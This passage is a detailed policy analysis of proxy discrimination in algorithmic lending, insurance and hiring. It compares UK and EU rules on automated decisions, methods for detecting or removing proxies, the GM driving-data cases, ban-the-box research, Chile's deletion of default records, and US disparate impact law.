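Random selection gives every student the same chance of a check. Like community rating in health insurance, it leaves no decision for proxies to influence. It also gives DUO an unbiased sample for estimating how common abuse is in each group. But if the old criteria had any predictive value, inspectors will visit more honest students for each case of abuse they find. Random selection also does not control how inspectors behave during visits.

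Amnesty International's *Profiled without protection* concludes that DUO discriminated by race and by social and economic status. The GDPR's list of special categories does not include social and economic status. Banning migration background as an input would not have changed DUO's formula, which did not use it. Someone would have had to notice the disparity before banning the three criteria the formula did use.

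### Britain's new trigger

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but it has since changed the rules on automated decisions. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026. In *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, the lawyer Emma Erskine-Fox describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards".

The first step is to ask whether a decision is significant, meaning that it has a legal or similarly serious effect, and whether it involves no meaningful human involvement. If so, the next step depends on the type of data:

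- If the decision uses no special category data, the organisation may generally let the computer decide. It must tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.
- If the decision is based even partly on special category data, the old prohibition largely survives. The organisation needs explicit consent for all the personal data it uses. Otherwise a contract must require the decision, or a law must require or authorise it, and the processing must also serve a substantial public interest.

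A British lender can let software refuse a loan based on income, debts and postcode. If the software also uses a medical record, a stricter rule applies, even though the consequences for the applicant may be the same.

This gives lenders a reason to leave out medical records, which protects privacy, but no reason to check whether income, debts and postcode together reveal similar information. The new rules would also have done little about either Dutch system. Neither nationality nor DUO's three criteria are special category data in themselves, and staff took part in the selection in both systems, so the provisions on automated decisions might not have applied. However, the Act requires organisations to consider how far a decision relies on profiling when they judge whether a human was meaningfully involved.

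The question of inferred traits now matters more in Britain. A lender whose model uses shopping records that reveal an illness must meet the stricter conditions if those records count as health data, but otherwise the safeguards are enough. The Act doesn't settle whether they count, because it refers back to the definition in Article 9. British courts may consider the three European judgments but do not have to follow them. A very wide reading of the definition would move many ordinary decisions back under the prohibition that Parliament had just relaxed.

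Britain has loosened purpose limitation as well. Hogan Lovells' *AI and Automated Decision-Making in the UK (Part I)* says organisations now have considerably more freedom to reuse personal data for training AI, and calls the combined reforms the largest departure from the EU's rules since Brexit. A lender may therefore find it easier to build a model from data that customers gave for another reason. The strictest limit on that model's decisions still depends on whether anyone classifies the data as sensitive.

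## Can a rule forbid proxies as well?

A ban on proxies is meant to stop a model from inferring information that another rule withholds. Some laws name specific proxies. For example, some American states restrict the use of education and occupation in car insurance. Such a list is easy to enforce, but a model can still use proxies that the list omits. A general ban would cover those, but it needs a workable definition of a proxy.

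### Almost everything correlates with something

By the simplest definition, a feature is a proxy if it correlates with a protected attribute. A rule forbidding all such proxies would leave very few useful features. Income, debt and credit scores, for example, all correlate with race in the United States. There are also so many ways to measure correlation that Tschantz worries about auditors going "proxy fishing".

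The answer also depends on whom the auditor measures. Tschantz imagines a hiring tool that uses a feature uncorrelated with the protected attribute worldwide, strongly correlated with it in the United States, uncorrelated in Georgia and strongly correlated in Atlanta. If the tool is sold everywhere but is most popular in Atlanta, it is unclear which correlation should count.

Requiring a strong correlation doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a model predicts sickle cell anaemia from a test for the gene variant involved in the disease. The variant correlates with race, but it would be odd to call the test a proxy for race, because it is much more closely connected to the disease.

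Tschantz narrows the definition by distinguishing a feature's capacity to serve as a proxy from its actual use as one. A model uses a feature if changing that feature alone can change the prediction. This excludes fewer features than one might hope, because some algorithms give a little weight to every feature that helps at all. The gene test also meets both conditions, since it correlates with race and the model uses it.

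A useful next check is to add the protected attribute to the model and see whether the feature still predicts anything, as Prince and Schwarcz did with the Facebook group. Fagan's *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) applies the same kind of check to an imaginary bank that predicts default from surname changes and the number of joint bank accounts. Neither feature helps predict default once marital status is in the model. Adding race to the sickle cell model would presumably leave the weight on the gene test almost unchanged.

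This check can also mislead. Tschantz points out that if two features carry identical information, some algorithms split the weight equally between them. Each feature then loses half its weight when the other is added to the model, so the check can't show which one is a proxy for the other.

### The input accountability test

*Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, bases its test on *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a 1977 US Supreme Court case. A prison system wanted guards who were strong enough for the job. It could not observe applicants' strength, so it set a minimum height and weight, which excluded many women. The Court accepted that strength could be a legitimate requirement, but rejected the minimums because the prison system had no evidence of how they related to the strength the job needed.

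The resulting "input accountability test" has three steps:

1. Identify the target, meaning the quality the firm wants to predict, and check that it is a legitimate business necessity.
2. Split the variation in a feature into the part that tracks the target and the part left over.
3. Check whether the leftover part correlates with the protected attribute. If it does, the feature fails.

Suppose that a job requires strength, and a rule forbids selecting applicants on any measure that differs on average between men and women of equal strength. If men are 12 cm taller on average than equally strong women, the rule forbids selecting on height. It allows a lifting test if men and women of equal strength get equal scores, even if far fewer women reach the pass mark. The rule therefore protects women who are strong enough for the job, but it allows disparities that come from strength itself.

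Forbidding proxies is stricter than requiring a feature to be predictive. A lender might find that living in a certain neighbourhood predicts default, but refusing everyone there penalises the residents who would have repaid.

The test depends on measuring the target correctly. Bartlett and colleagues describe a health algorithm that used the cost of past care to measure how sick patients were. Black patients had incurred lower costs than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm underestimated their needs. A feature that tracked cost perfectly would have no leftover part and would pass the test, even though it reproduced the whole error.

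Another problem is that with millions of records, even a trivial correlation is statistically significant, so someone has to decide how strong a correlation is too strong. The slides for Bartlett, Morse and colleagues' *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* conclude from an application to credit that firms could work with the results.

### Looking inside the model

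A model may combine harmless-looking features into a proxy during its calculations. In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) therefore examine the intermediate steps as well as the inputs. They break the model's code into parts and look for any part whose result is strongly associated with the protected attribute and influences the final decision. The auditor sets one threshold for the association and another for the influence.

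The association must hold in both directions, so the attribute must also predict the result of the step. Suppose a bank serves two mostly white postcodes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends in one mostly white postcode and one mostly Black one, it uses postcode, which reveals race, but the resulting division of applicants is unrelated to race. The method does not flag this bank, but it would flag one that lent only in the two mostly white postcodes. Datta and colleagues argue that a one-way test would rule out most machine learning models, because enough inputs together can predict almost any protected attribute.

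The method can also find discrimination that comparing approval rates would miss. In a variation on one of the paper's examples, a bank approves keen applicants from white postcodes and only lukewarm applicants from Black ones. If half the applicants in each group are keen, the bank approves 50% of both, but only the white applicants it approves are likely to take the loan. The method detects this discrimination from the step that sorts people by postcode.

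To use this method, an auditor needs the model's code, data on the protected attribute and an honest firm. The method can still miss a model that spreads its inference over many steps that each have little influence. People must also still judge whether a proxy is acceptable. Datta and colleagues note that business necessity can excuse some proxies, and that US law has not treated voluntary traits such as hairstyle as proxies, even when they correlate strongly with race.

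### Comparing whole models

Fagan sees only a limited case for banning proxies outright, mainly where a feature is a near-perfect substitute for the protected attribute or where removing it doesn't reduce accuracy. Otherwise, a court would compare the available models by their total proxy power, which is how much of the outcome the protected attribute indirectly explains through a model's features.

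Suppose two models predict repayment equally well. One uses credit scores, income and age, and race indirectly explains 8% of the variation in repayment. The other uses traces such as the applicant's type of phone and email address, and race indirectly explains 5%. Under Fagan's standard, the lender should use the second model. Lawmakers could later cap proxy power, as they learn what is achievable.

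A rule on total proxy power avoids arguments about whether each feature is a proxy, but total proxy power is hard to measure. One method multiplies each feature's correlation with race by its importance in the model and adds up the results. Another measures how much more of the outcome the model explains when race is added. Fagan warns that both methods can be inaccurate.

The method of adding race has a particularly serious flaw: it gives a better result to a model that has already reconstructed race. In the magazine example, if costs vary only between the two groups, one feature explains 36% of the variation and adding group membership explains the other 64%. Ten such features explain 95%, so adding membership explains only another 5%. The ten-feature model would therefore appear to have much less proxy power, although its prices depend almost entirely on inferring the group.

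### A threshold for single features

Sharma works for Upstart, a US company that runs an AI lending marketplace. Upstart funded the research and has applied for patents on the methods. Sharma's test measures how well a feature can reveal a person's group, regardless of how the model uses the feature.

The test divides a feature's values into regions, such as ten bands of income, and calculates the group's share of the people in each. The feature fails if that share reaches a threshold in any region. Averages can hide such regions. In one simulation, a group made up about 20% of the population but 91% of the most revealing region, yet the feature's overall correlation with the group was only 0.02. The test also flagged "husband" and "wife" in the census data that Weerts and colleagues had examined.

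A fixed threshold of 95% would protect small minorities less than larger groups. Reaching 95% takes evidence of 19 to 1 for a group that is half the population but about 614 to 1 for a group that is 3% of it, because the odds start at 3 to 97 instead of 1 to 1. A feature could therefore be a very strong clue to membership of the small group and still be allowed.

Sharma instead fixes the strength of evidence, B, and calculates a different threshold for each group from its share of the population, π:

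T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

With B set at 19, the thresholds are:

| Group's share of the population | Share of a region at which the feature fails |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 3% | 37% |

Under the formula, the firm chooses B. Sharma suggests looking at how revealing accepted features such as credit scores are, which would be a more precise version of the informal variable lists that banks already keep. The choice of B can determine whether a feature passes. In a 2018 survey of Californians, people in a residual racial category made up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma. Education therefore fails as a feature if B is 3, which puts the threshold at 28%, but passes if B is 19, which puts it at about 72%.

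The test's main limitation is that it examines features one at a time. The magazine subscription was four times as common in group B as in group A, so it passes under a limit of 19. Ten such features would each pass, yet the model that used them still produced a price gap of 95, compared with 100 originally. Sharma acknowledges that combinations of features can escape the test and suggests checks for disparate impact to deal with them. A firm could instead test all its features jointly, but a rich dataset would usually fail, and the firm would not learn from the result what to remove.

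### Adjusting a feature

A firm can sometimes modify a revealing feature instead of keeping it as it is or deleting it. The length of someone's credit history helps predict repayment but also reveals age. A lender could count any history longer than ten years as ten, which would still identify new borrowers but no longer single out the oldest applicants.

Sharma generalises this with a "feature adjuster", a second model that raises or lowers each person's value until no region reveals too much about group membership. Training the adjuster requires group membership data, but using it on new applicants does not. In the Californian data, where the task was to predict who earned over $50,000, one version reduced the group's share of the most revealing region from 29% to 16%. It kept about 77% of the accuracy that education had added, though education had added little, since deleting it lowered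 the AUC only from 0.896 to 0.887.

The adjuster works because the other features jointly carry information about the group, and it uses that information to determine how to change each value. The final model has those features too, so it may still be able to infer the group from them.

### The discrimination-free price

Another approach is to leave the features as they are and stop the model from using them to guess the group. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Task Network Approach for Calculating Discrimination-Free Insurance Prices*, set out the calculation. The insurer first trains a model with the protected attribute included. For each customer, it then predicts the cost as if the customer belonged to each group in turn, and averages these predictions using a fixed group mix:

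Discrimination-free price = Σ E[Y | X, d] × P\*(d), added up over all groups d

The fixed mix, P\*(d), is usually each group's share of all customers. A blind price instead uses each group's share among people with the same features, which is how the price comes to include the guess about the group.

Suppose that groups A and B are the same size. Every customer costs 100, plus 100 for members of group B, plus 40 for anyone with a certain feature. The feature occurs in 20% of group A and 80% of group B.

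| | Without the feature | With the feature | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost, group A | 100 | 140 | 40 |
| Cost, group B | 200 | 240 | 40 |
| Blind price | 120 | 220 | 100 |
| Discrimination-free price | 150 | 190 | 40 |

Of the people with the feature, 80% belong to group B, so their blind price is 140 + 0.8 × 100 = 220. Of those without it, 20% belong to group B, so their blind price is 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 120. The feature adds 100 to the blind price, and 60 of that is a charge for being more likely to belong to group B. The discrimination-free prices add half of the group difference to everyone's bill, so the feature adds only its actual cost of 40. Deleting the feature would remove that 40 as well, and everyone would pay 170.

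Group averages still differ under discrimination-free prices. Group A pays 158 on average and group B pays 182, compared with 140 and 200 under blind prices. The remaining gap of 24 arises because the feature is more common in group B.

In the earlier smoking example, the same calculation reduces the extra charge for smokers from 5.3 claims per 100 customers to 1.6, which lies between the real differences between smokers and nonsmokers among women and among men. But the insurer would collect about 1% too little to cover its claims, so it would have to raise all prices slightly or choose a different group mix.

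### What it costs in accuracy

In the example with two groups, the blind price differs from a customer's expected cost by 32 on average. The discrimination-free price differs by 50 for every customer, overcharging group A and undercharging group B.

An insurer that was the only one to adopt these prices would also lose money. A rival with blind prices could charge people without the feature 120 instead of 150. The first insurer would be left with customers who pay 190 and cost 220 on average. A rule requiring discrimination-free prices would therefore have to apply to the whole market.

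The effect on real prices may be much smaller. Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, measured proxy effects for gender in two insurance datasets. In one, they changed one rating factor at a time for 1,000 policyholders and split the price change into the factor's own effect and the effect of guessing gender from it. The median own effect was 9.6% of the average premium, and the median proxy effect was 0.24%. In the other, a motor insurance portfolio, blind and discrimination-free prices were very close.

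In the first dataset, the eleven rating factors predicted gender only weakly, and women's expected claims were just 8% higher than those of men with the same factors. Proxy effects are likely to be larger where the features predict group membership better or the groups differ more. Abootalebi and colleagues also used deliberately simple models, so the effects could be larger in a model with thousands of features. But for portfolios like these, a ban on proxy effects would be easy to obey and would change very little.

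Removing proxy effects doesn't always narrow the gap between groups. One important rating factor in the first dataset reduced expected claims and was more common among women. Because women otherwise claimed slightly more, the blind model gave too small a discount for this factor. Correcting the discount would increase it, which would mostly benefit women and widen the price difference the factor creates between men and women.

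### The need for protected data

All these methods for finding or removing proxies need data on the protected attribute for at least some people. If a law bans both proxies and the collection of that data, the ban on proxies is therefore hard to comply with.

The data on group membership can be incomplete. Lindholm and colleagues designed a neural network that estimates what each customer would cost as a member of each group, and how likely the customer is to belong to each. It combines these estimates into a blind price, which it can compare with actual claims even for customers whose group is unknown. In tests on 100,000 simulated policies, it greatly outperformed a conventional network trained only on the complete records. Once trained, it can price new customers without knowing their group.

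The problem is harder with several protected attributes. Miao and Pesenti (2026), in *Discrimination-Insensitive Pricing*, adjust the probabilities used in pricing until small changes in a protected attribute no longer affect the price. There may be no single adjustment that works for several attributes at once, so they make one for each and merge them. Their method also uses the protected data to build the model.

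Firms without such data can use imputed group membership, but imputation can hide proxies. Suppose the estimates give every member of a group a 90% probability of belonging and every non-member 10%. A region where 95% of people are members will appear to have 86% membership, and Sharma's test won't flag it unless the firm lowers the threshold. A lender that estimates race from addresses also can't rely on those estimates to test whether addresses reveal race.

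### The legal objection

Using race to remove its influence may itself break US law. Sharma notes that the legality of using group data in model development is unsettled. The discrimination-free price has a good defence, because customers with the same permitted features always pay the same, but race still affects the price through the model's training. Fagan cites the legal scholar Pauline Kim, who argues that some such corrections do not count as discrimination, but also the legal scholar Sandra Mayson, who notes that using race in a model may be intentional discrimination.

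In its 2023 ruling against race-based university admissions, *Students for Fair Admissions*, the US Supreme Court repeated that "what cannot be done directly cannot be done indirectly". That principle supports a ban on proxies, but the Court's opposition to using race also makes it riskier for a firm to correct for proxies.

Testing for proxies also creates evidence that can be used against a firm. Fagan argues that a firm looks much more like an intentional discriminator if it keeps using a feature it knows stands in for race. Since federal credit rules now cover only intentional proxies, a lender may be safer if it never checks. Tschantz describes a proposal by Daniel Westreich and James Grimmelmann that would reduce this incentive not to check in employment law. If a model produced a disparity, the employer would have to explain why the model's features were not merely standing in for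 race. If the employer could not, a court would treat it as having used race.

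## When does restricting an input prevent the harm?

A model can act on a withheld fact only if its other data reveal something about that fact and the firm is free to use the result. The case for input rules is strongest when one of these conditions fails. Input rules can also directly prevent harms that occur before any model runs.

### Harm from the collection itself

General Motors (GM) launched Smart Driver in 2015 as part of OnStar, its connected-car service, and presented it as a way to drive more safely. The feature recorded behaviour including hard braking, high speeds and late-night driving. *GM to pay $220m to settle claims it sold Smart Driver data* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint in which the state of Oregon alleges that GM sold the data to two brokers, Verisk and LexisNexis Risk Solutions. The brokers turned the data into driver ratings for insurers, and some insurers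 used the ratings to set premiums. From 2018 GM also collected each car's precise location every three seconds.

According to the California Attorney General's *When It Comes to Data Privacy* (2026), GM sold the names, locations and driving data of hundreds of thousands of Californians between 2020 and 2024. Investigators found no effect on their premiums, probably because state law bars insurers from using driving data to set rates. This ban on use therefore seems to have protected Californians from higher premiums, but it didn't help people who didn't want a data broker to know where they worked, worshipped and took their children to school.

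California's case against GM relied on purpose limitation and data minimisation, because the company had kept the data long after it stopped needing them to run OnStar, and had then sold them. GM would not have broken an outcome rule that compared Californians' premiums. It agreed to pay $12.75 million, subject to court approval.

Fear of how others might use information can also do harm. New blood tests can help doctors diagnose Alzheimer's disease, and treatment works best early, but someone who expects to lose her job over a bad result may not take the test. She then loses the medical benefit even if no employer would have asked for the result. An outcome rule may not reassure her, because it mostly offers a remedy after an employer has treated her badly. The Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's* makes this argument for an Illinois law that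 extends the state's genetic privacy rules to such tests from January 2027.

### Facts that other data do not reveal

The federal Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 bars health insurers and employers from basing decisions on genetic information. A healthy 30-year-old who carries the gene variant for Huntington's disease may have no symptoms for years, so a model could infer little about her carrier status from her medical file or purchases. The best substitute is family history, since the child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the variant. The Act counts family history as genetic information, so insurers and employers can't base decisions on that either.

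However, substitutes can appear later. A blood test for amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease, does not examine genes, so it generally falls outside the Act, though it may reveal more about someone's future health than a genetic test would. Penn LDI's *Biomarker Tests and Gaps in Legal Protection* (2026), a discussion with the bioethicist Emily Largent, warns that people may lose jobs and insurance because of such gaps. Online data could create another gap, as in the earlier example of a life insurer that uses membership of a Facebook group about BRCA tests.

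The federal Act also leaves out life, disability and long-term care insurance. In 2026, California passed its own law on genetic information in insurance, AB 1798, which The ALS Association welcomed in *Governor Newsom Signs Landmark Genetic Privacy Act, Protecting Californians from Insurance Discrimination* (2026). Insurers usually object to such laws on the grounds that people who learn they are at high risk will buy more cover.

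Research on criminal records also suggests that deleting a record helps only when employers have little other information about the applicant. In *Can you Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, Agan, Garin and colleagues (2024) studied US laws that remove existing records. On average, people whose records were removed did no better in the labour market. The exception was gig work through online platforms, which often check criminal records but not employment histories. An ordinary employer can still see the years of missing or poorly paid work that followed a conviction. The researchers attribute their results to early career damage that is hard to undo, so the work history may be more than a proxy for the record.

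### Cutting off the flow of data

An insurer can't use a braking record to set prices if it never receives the record. In January 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, finalised an order that bans GM for five years from giving location and driving data to consumer reporting agencies, a category that includes the two brokers. For 20 years GM must also get drivers' express consent before it collects, uses or shares such data, with exceptions such as sending a car's location to emergency services. In October 2026 GM, without admitting wrongdoing, agreed to pay $220 million to 35 states and the District of Columbia, and again agreed to get consent.

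The order works well as an input rule because the data came from one source and passed through only a few companies. It is weaker on data GM has already shared. GM must ask recipients to delete those data, and it must stop sharing with any recipient that does not confirm receiving the request, but a recipient can confirm receipt without deleting anything.

Trade associations for insurers and data companies asked the FTC to drop the five-year ban, arguing that it would harm consumers and limit competition in insurance priced by driving behaviour. The FTC (2026) replied that GM had misled its customers, and that drivers who want a discount can still send data to their insurer through a phone app or a device in the car.

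Letting drivers choose whether to share their data can still put pressure on those who would prefer not to. Suppose half of an insurer's customers are careful drivers who cost $400 a year, and half are careless drivers who cost $800. Without driving data, the insurer charges everyone $600. It then offers a price of $400 to anyone who shares their data and turns out to be careful. If all the careful drivers accept, the insurer knows that the remaining customers cost $800 and charges them that much. Everyone now pays what they would have paid if the insurer had tracked them all. A careful driver who later withdraws her data to protect her privacy also pays $800.

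Denying insurers driving data can also make their pricing less fair. As the earlier telematics example suggests, an insurer without such data has more to gain from guessing a driver's sex and must rely more on cruder facts such as age and address. A ban on intrusive but accurate data can therefore increase the weight given to group traits, unless the law restricts those too.

### Limits on prices and refusals

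Before 2014, health insurers in most US states could ask people buying their own insurance about their medical history, and then charge them more or refuse them. The Affordable Care Act now requires insurers in the individual and small-group markets to accept every applicant, and lets premiums vary only with age, tobacco use, location and whether the policy covers a family. An insurer might still infer from shopping records that an applicant has diabetes, but it can't lawfully use that guess to raise her premium or turn her away, as it could if the law had banned only health questions.

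Insurers still have a reason to avoid sick customers. Suppose two people each pay $500 a month, but one needs $200 of care and the other needs $2,500. The insurer can't reject the second person, but it can design a plan that she won't want. It can leave specialist hospitals out of its network, or make patients pay a large share of the price of the drugs she takes. In 2014 patient groups complained to federal regulators that four insurers in Florida had put all their HIV drugs in the most expensive tier. Such a plan offers everyone the same terms, and the insurer doesn't need to know who has HIV. Insurers can also aim their advertising at healthier people.

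The Act reduces this incentive through risk adjustment, which moves money from insurers with healthier customers to insurers with sicker ones. In the example, a transfer of $2,000 a month for the second customer would cover the whole loss. But the formula predicts costs imperfectly, so an insurer can still gain by avoiding patients whose costs exceed the premium and transfer combined. The formula also uses customers' diagnoses, so the system has to process the same health information that insurers may not use to set prices.

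Charging healthy and sick people the same price can also lead healthy people to go without insurance, as with other bans on rating factors. The Affordable Care Act tried to keep them in the market with subsidies and, until 2019, a tax penalty for being uninsured. Insurers selling short-term plans, which are exempt from the pricing rules, can still ask about applicants' health and attract the healthiest customers with lower premiums.

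### Hiding criminal records from employers

Many American job applications used to include a box to tick if the applicant had a criminal conviction. By 2021, 37 states and about 150 cities and counties had passed some kind of "ban the box" law, which usually delays the question until after an interview or a conditional job offer. Supporters hoped to help people with records, and also Black men, who are more likely to have a record.

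Agan and Starr (2018), in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, sent about 15,000 online applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after each place adopted its ban-the-box law in 2015. They gave each applicant a distinctively Black or white name and varied at random whether he had a felony conviction. Many employers had never asked about convictions, so the researchers could compare the change in the racial gap at employers that had to remove the question with the change at those that had never asked it.

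Employers whose job applications had a box asking about criminal records were 63% more likely to call back an applicant without a record than one with a record. Before laws made these employers remove the box, white applicants received 7% more callbacks from them than similar Black applicants. After they removed it, the gap grew to 43%.

Differences between the applicants are unlikely to explain the change in callbacks, since the researchers invented the applicants. Agan and Starr (2016) find some support for two explanations in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination*, an earlier version of the study. Employers may have called fewer Black applicants without records because they suspected they had one, and more white applicants with records because they assumed they had none. Agan and Starr think employers relied on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ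 by race. Using race this way is illegal even if the idea is accurate, but it is hard to prove in a single case.

Doleac and Hansen (2018), in *The unintended consequences of "ban the box"*, measured employment rather than callbacks, using data from 2004 to 2014 from the Current Population Survey, a national household survey. They compared places that adopted the laws at different times, and focused on men aged 25 to 34 without a college degree. After a law took effect, Black men in this group were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job. Hispanic men were 2.3 points less likely, though the statistical support for that estimate was weaker.

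### Later evidence on jobs

Other researchers have cast serious doubt on the employment result. Burton and Wasser (2025), in *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, corrected errors in how the earlier study had recorded the laws. They still found a similar result in the Current Population Survey, but found no significant effect in the much larger American Community Survey. They could not fully explain the difference.

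Kaestner and Wang (2024), in *Ban-the-Box Laws*, extended the analysis to 2019, by which time many more laws covered private employers. They also found that employment among young Black men without a four-year degree fell by three to four percentage points up to 2014, but it then rose by about two points, and they found no significant effect over the whole period. The early fall came mainly from laws that covered only state government jobs. Kaestner and Wang consider it implausible that such laws caused the fall, and suggest that the finding may be spurious.

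Ban-the-box laws may also have done little for the people they were supposed to help. In *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, Rose (2021) linked earnings data to the court records of about 300,000 people in Washington State and found that Seattle's 2013 law had a negligible effect on the jobs and pay of people with convictions. Employers could still reject these applicants after a later background check, and many of the applicants may already have been applying to firms that didn't mind a record.

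Rose also points out limits to the callback experiment. Only 37% of the stores had asked about criminal records before the laws. The experiment gave half of its invented applicants a conviction, and it could not show where real people with convictions apply. After the laws, average callbacks across all employers rose slightly for both Black and white applicants.

The callback experiment remains good evidence that hiding criminal records can lead employers to rely more on race. The evidence that this reduced Black men's employment nationally is much weaker. In *Do ban-the-box policies increase the hiring of applicants with criminal records?*, a study of hiring at one large employer, Weiss, Dawson and colleagues (2025) suggest that employers may also respond by relying more on other criteria correlated with criminal history. That would be proxy use of the kind described earlier, with the criminal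 record as the withheld fact.

### Deleting defaults in Chile

In February 2012 Chile ordered its credit bureaus to stop reporting the existing defaults of anyone whose defaulted debt totaled less than 2.5 million pesos (about $5,000). The law cleared the records of about 2.8 million people, or 21% of adults. It was a one-time measure, partly intended to help people who had fallen into debt after the 2010 earthquake.

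Liberman, Neilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Equilibrium Effects of Information Deletion*, had data on every bank borrower in the country. They trained two sets of random forests to predict default, one with the deleted records and one without. For each person, the difference between the two predictions shows how the deletion would change a lender's estimate of the risk. The researchers then compared the borrowing of people whose estimates rose or fell with that of people whose estimates stayed the same:

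| Effect of deletion on estimated risk | Average change in estimated risk | Change in borrowing |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate fell | −29% | +11.8% |
| Estimate rose | +22% | −6.4% |
| Both groups together | | −3.5% |

People whose defaults were deleted benefited, as the law intended. But the estimates rose for 61% of the population, so total borrowing fell by about $40 million over six months. The people whose estimates rose most were poorer, borrowed small amounts and closely resembled those who gained most, except that they had no default on record. The median interest rate on small loans rose from 26% to about 31%, while rates on large loans did not change.

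These estimates assume that the groups' borrowing would have followed similar trends without the law, as it had in earlier periods. They also assume that the deletion did not affect people whose risk estimates stayed the same, which the researchers checked by comparing defaulters just above and just below the limit. The estimates exclude benefits outside the credit market, such as a better chance of a job, and the value of a second chance for someone who defaulted through bad luck.

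They also simulated a ban on using gender, which raised predicted default mostly for women. The audit of the American lending platform found error in the same direction.

A similar change in the United States also shifted credit between groups. In 2017, credit bureaus removed public records other than bankruptcies from consumer credit reports. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* reports that people whose records were removed were 1.2 percentage points more likely to have a credit card a year later. Credit also shifted among people who had never had such a record, away from those in parts of the market where the records had been common.

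### Why people with good records lose

The same mechanism can explain the callbacks in New Jersey and New York and the loans in Chile. When decision-makers can't see a record, they judge each person by the average of everyone who looks similar. The earlier formula for a blind prediction also applies, with the hidden record in place of the protected attribute.

Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose risk of default is above 15%. Borrowers with a past default have a 40% risk, and those without one have a 10% risk. In a poor district, 30 of 100 applicants have a past default, compared with 5 of 100 in a rich district:

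| | Poor district | Rich district |
|---|---|---|
| Loans when the lender sees past defaults | 70 | 95 |
| Average risk | 19% | 11.5% |
| Loans when the lender sees only the district | 0 | 100 |

Hiding the defaults helps five people in the rich district who have defaulted. It also leads the lender to reject 70 people in the poor district who have never defaulted, and it does nothing for the 30 there who have. With a cut-off of 20%, the lender would instead accept everyone in both districts, so the effect of hiding a record depends on how cautious the decision-maker is.

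More information can help a disadvantaged group for the same reason. Doleac and Hansen cite research by Abigail Wozniak, who found that Black employment rose by 7% to 30% when employers required drug tests, with the largest gains for low-skilled Black men. The tests let applicants who did not use drugs prove it. Testing helps a group in this way only if employers had expected worse results from its members than the tests show. David Autor and David Scarborough found that personality tests at a national firm did not change the racial mix of its staff.

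### Arguments that do not depend on results

Some people would keep input rules even if the rules left prices and hiring unchanged, partly for reasons of dignity. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the US Supreme Court held that an employer could not base the terms of a pension plan on the prediction that women live longer than men. The prediction was accurate, but civil rights law protects individual women, many of whom will not live longer than the average man.

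Withholding one fact can lead decision-makers to rely more on group traits. When job applications asked about convictions, a Black applicant with no conviction could show that by leaving the box blank. After a ban on the question, an employer might judge him by his name. The dignity argument for restricting an input is more convincing when the question itself is insulting, as when a lender asks a woman about contraception. Banning the question spares her from having to discuss it, even if the lender guesses the answer. The argument also supports banning the explicit use of race or sex, but it does not explain why an unspoken inference with the same effect should be acceptable.

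Another argument for restricting an input is that a society can use the law to express what it accepts. By banning pricing by race, it declares that race is not a legitimate reason to charge someone more. That may matter to people whose parents were openly refused service, even if average prices barely change. However, a firm can then answer a complaint about unequal results by pointing out that its model doesn't use the protected trait, as Goldman Sachs did with the Apple Card. A society can express the same disapproval of discrimination through an outcome rule without giving the firm that answer.

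Defenders also say that input rules are easier to enforce. Seattle's labour office made 184 inquiries to employers about its ban-the-box law by the end of 2015, and most of its investigations ended in settlements. But an employer can quietly search for an applicant's record before the law allows it. Kaestner and Wang cite a survey of the Minneapolis–St Paul area in which 21% of businesses still had the banned question about criminal records on their application forms in 2016. If firms ignore a rule that anyone can check by reading the form, regulators will find it even harder to police data that companies exchange privately. GM began selling driving data in 2015, and California opened its investigation into the sales only after the *New York Times* reported on them in 2024.

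## How does US lending law judge a lender by its results?

A regulator who can't tell what data a lender has bought can still count whom the lender approved. A disparate impact claim starts from that count and has three steps:

1. Disparity: the person complaining identifies a practice, such as a minimum income or a scoring model, and shows that it harms a protected group more than others.
2. Justification: the lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
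3. Alternative: the practice is still unlawful if a less discriminatory alternative exists, meaning another practice that would meet the same need about as well with a smaller disparity.

Suppose a bank refuses overdrafts to anyone who earns less than $30,000, and this excludes more women than men. The bank might answer that people on lower incomes default more often. A woman it refused could reply that a limit on debts relative to income would predict default just as well and exclude fewer women. The bank's motives don't matter at any step, but the complainant usually has to prove that the alternative exists, which is hard without seeing the bank's data.

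### From Griggs to mortgage lending

The test comes from employment law. Duke Power had kept Black workers at a North Carolina plant in its lowest-paid department. From 1955 it required a high-school diploma for new workers in every other department, and in 1965 it added two general aptitude tests. In the 1960 census, 34% of white men in the state had finished high school, compared with 12% of Black men. White employees without diplomas who were hired before the requirement did the same jobs well. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against the company because it could not show that its requirements were related to job performance. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), the Court added that even if an employer showed this, workers could win by pointing to a less harmful way of selecting people.

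Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 and extended it to race and other characteristics in 1976. A Senate committee report that year said that courts and agencies could look at the effects of a lender's practices, with *Griggs* and *Albemarle* as guides. The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rules at the time, put the "effects test" into a footnote of Regulation B in 1977. The CFPB, which took over the regulation in 2011, removed the test in 2026, mainly on the ground that the footnote relied only on this legislative history and not on the wording of the Act.

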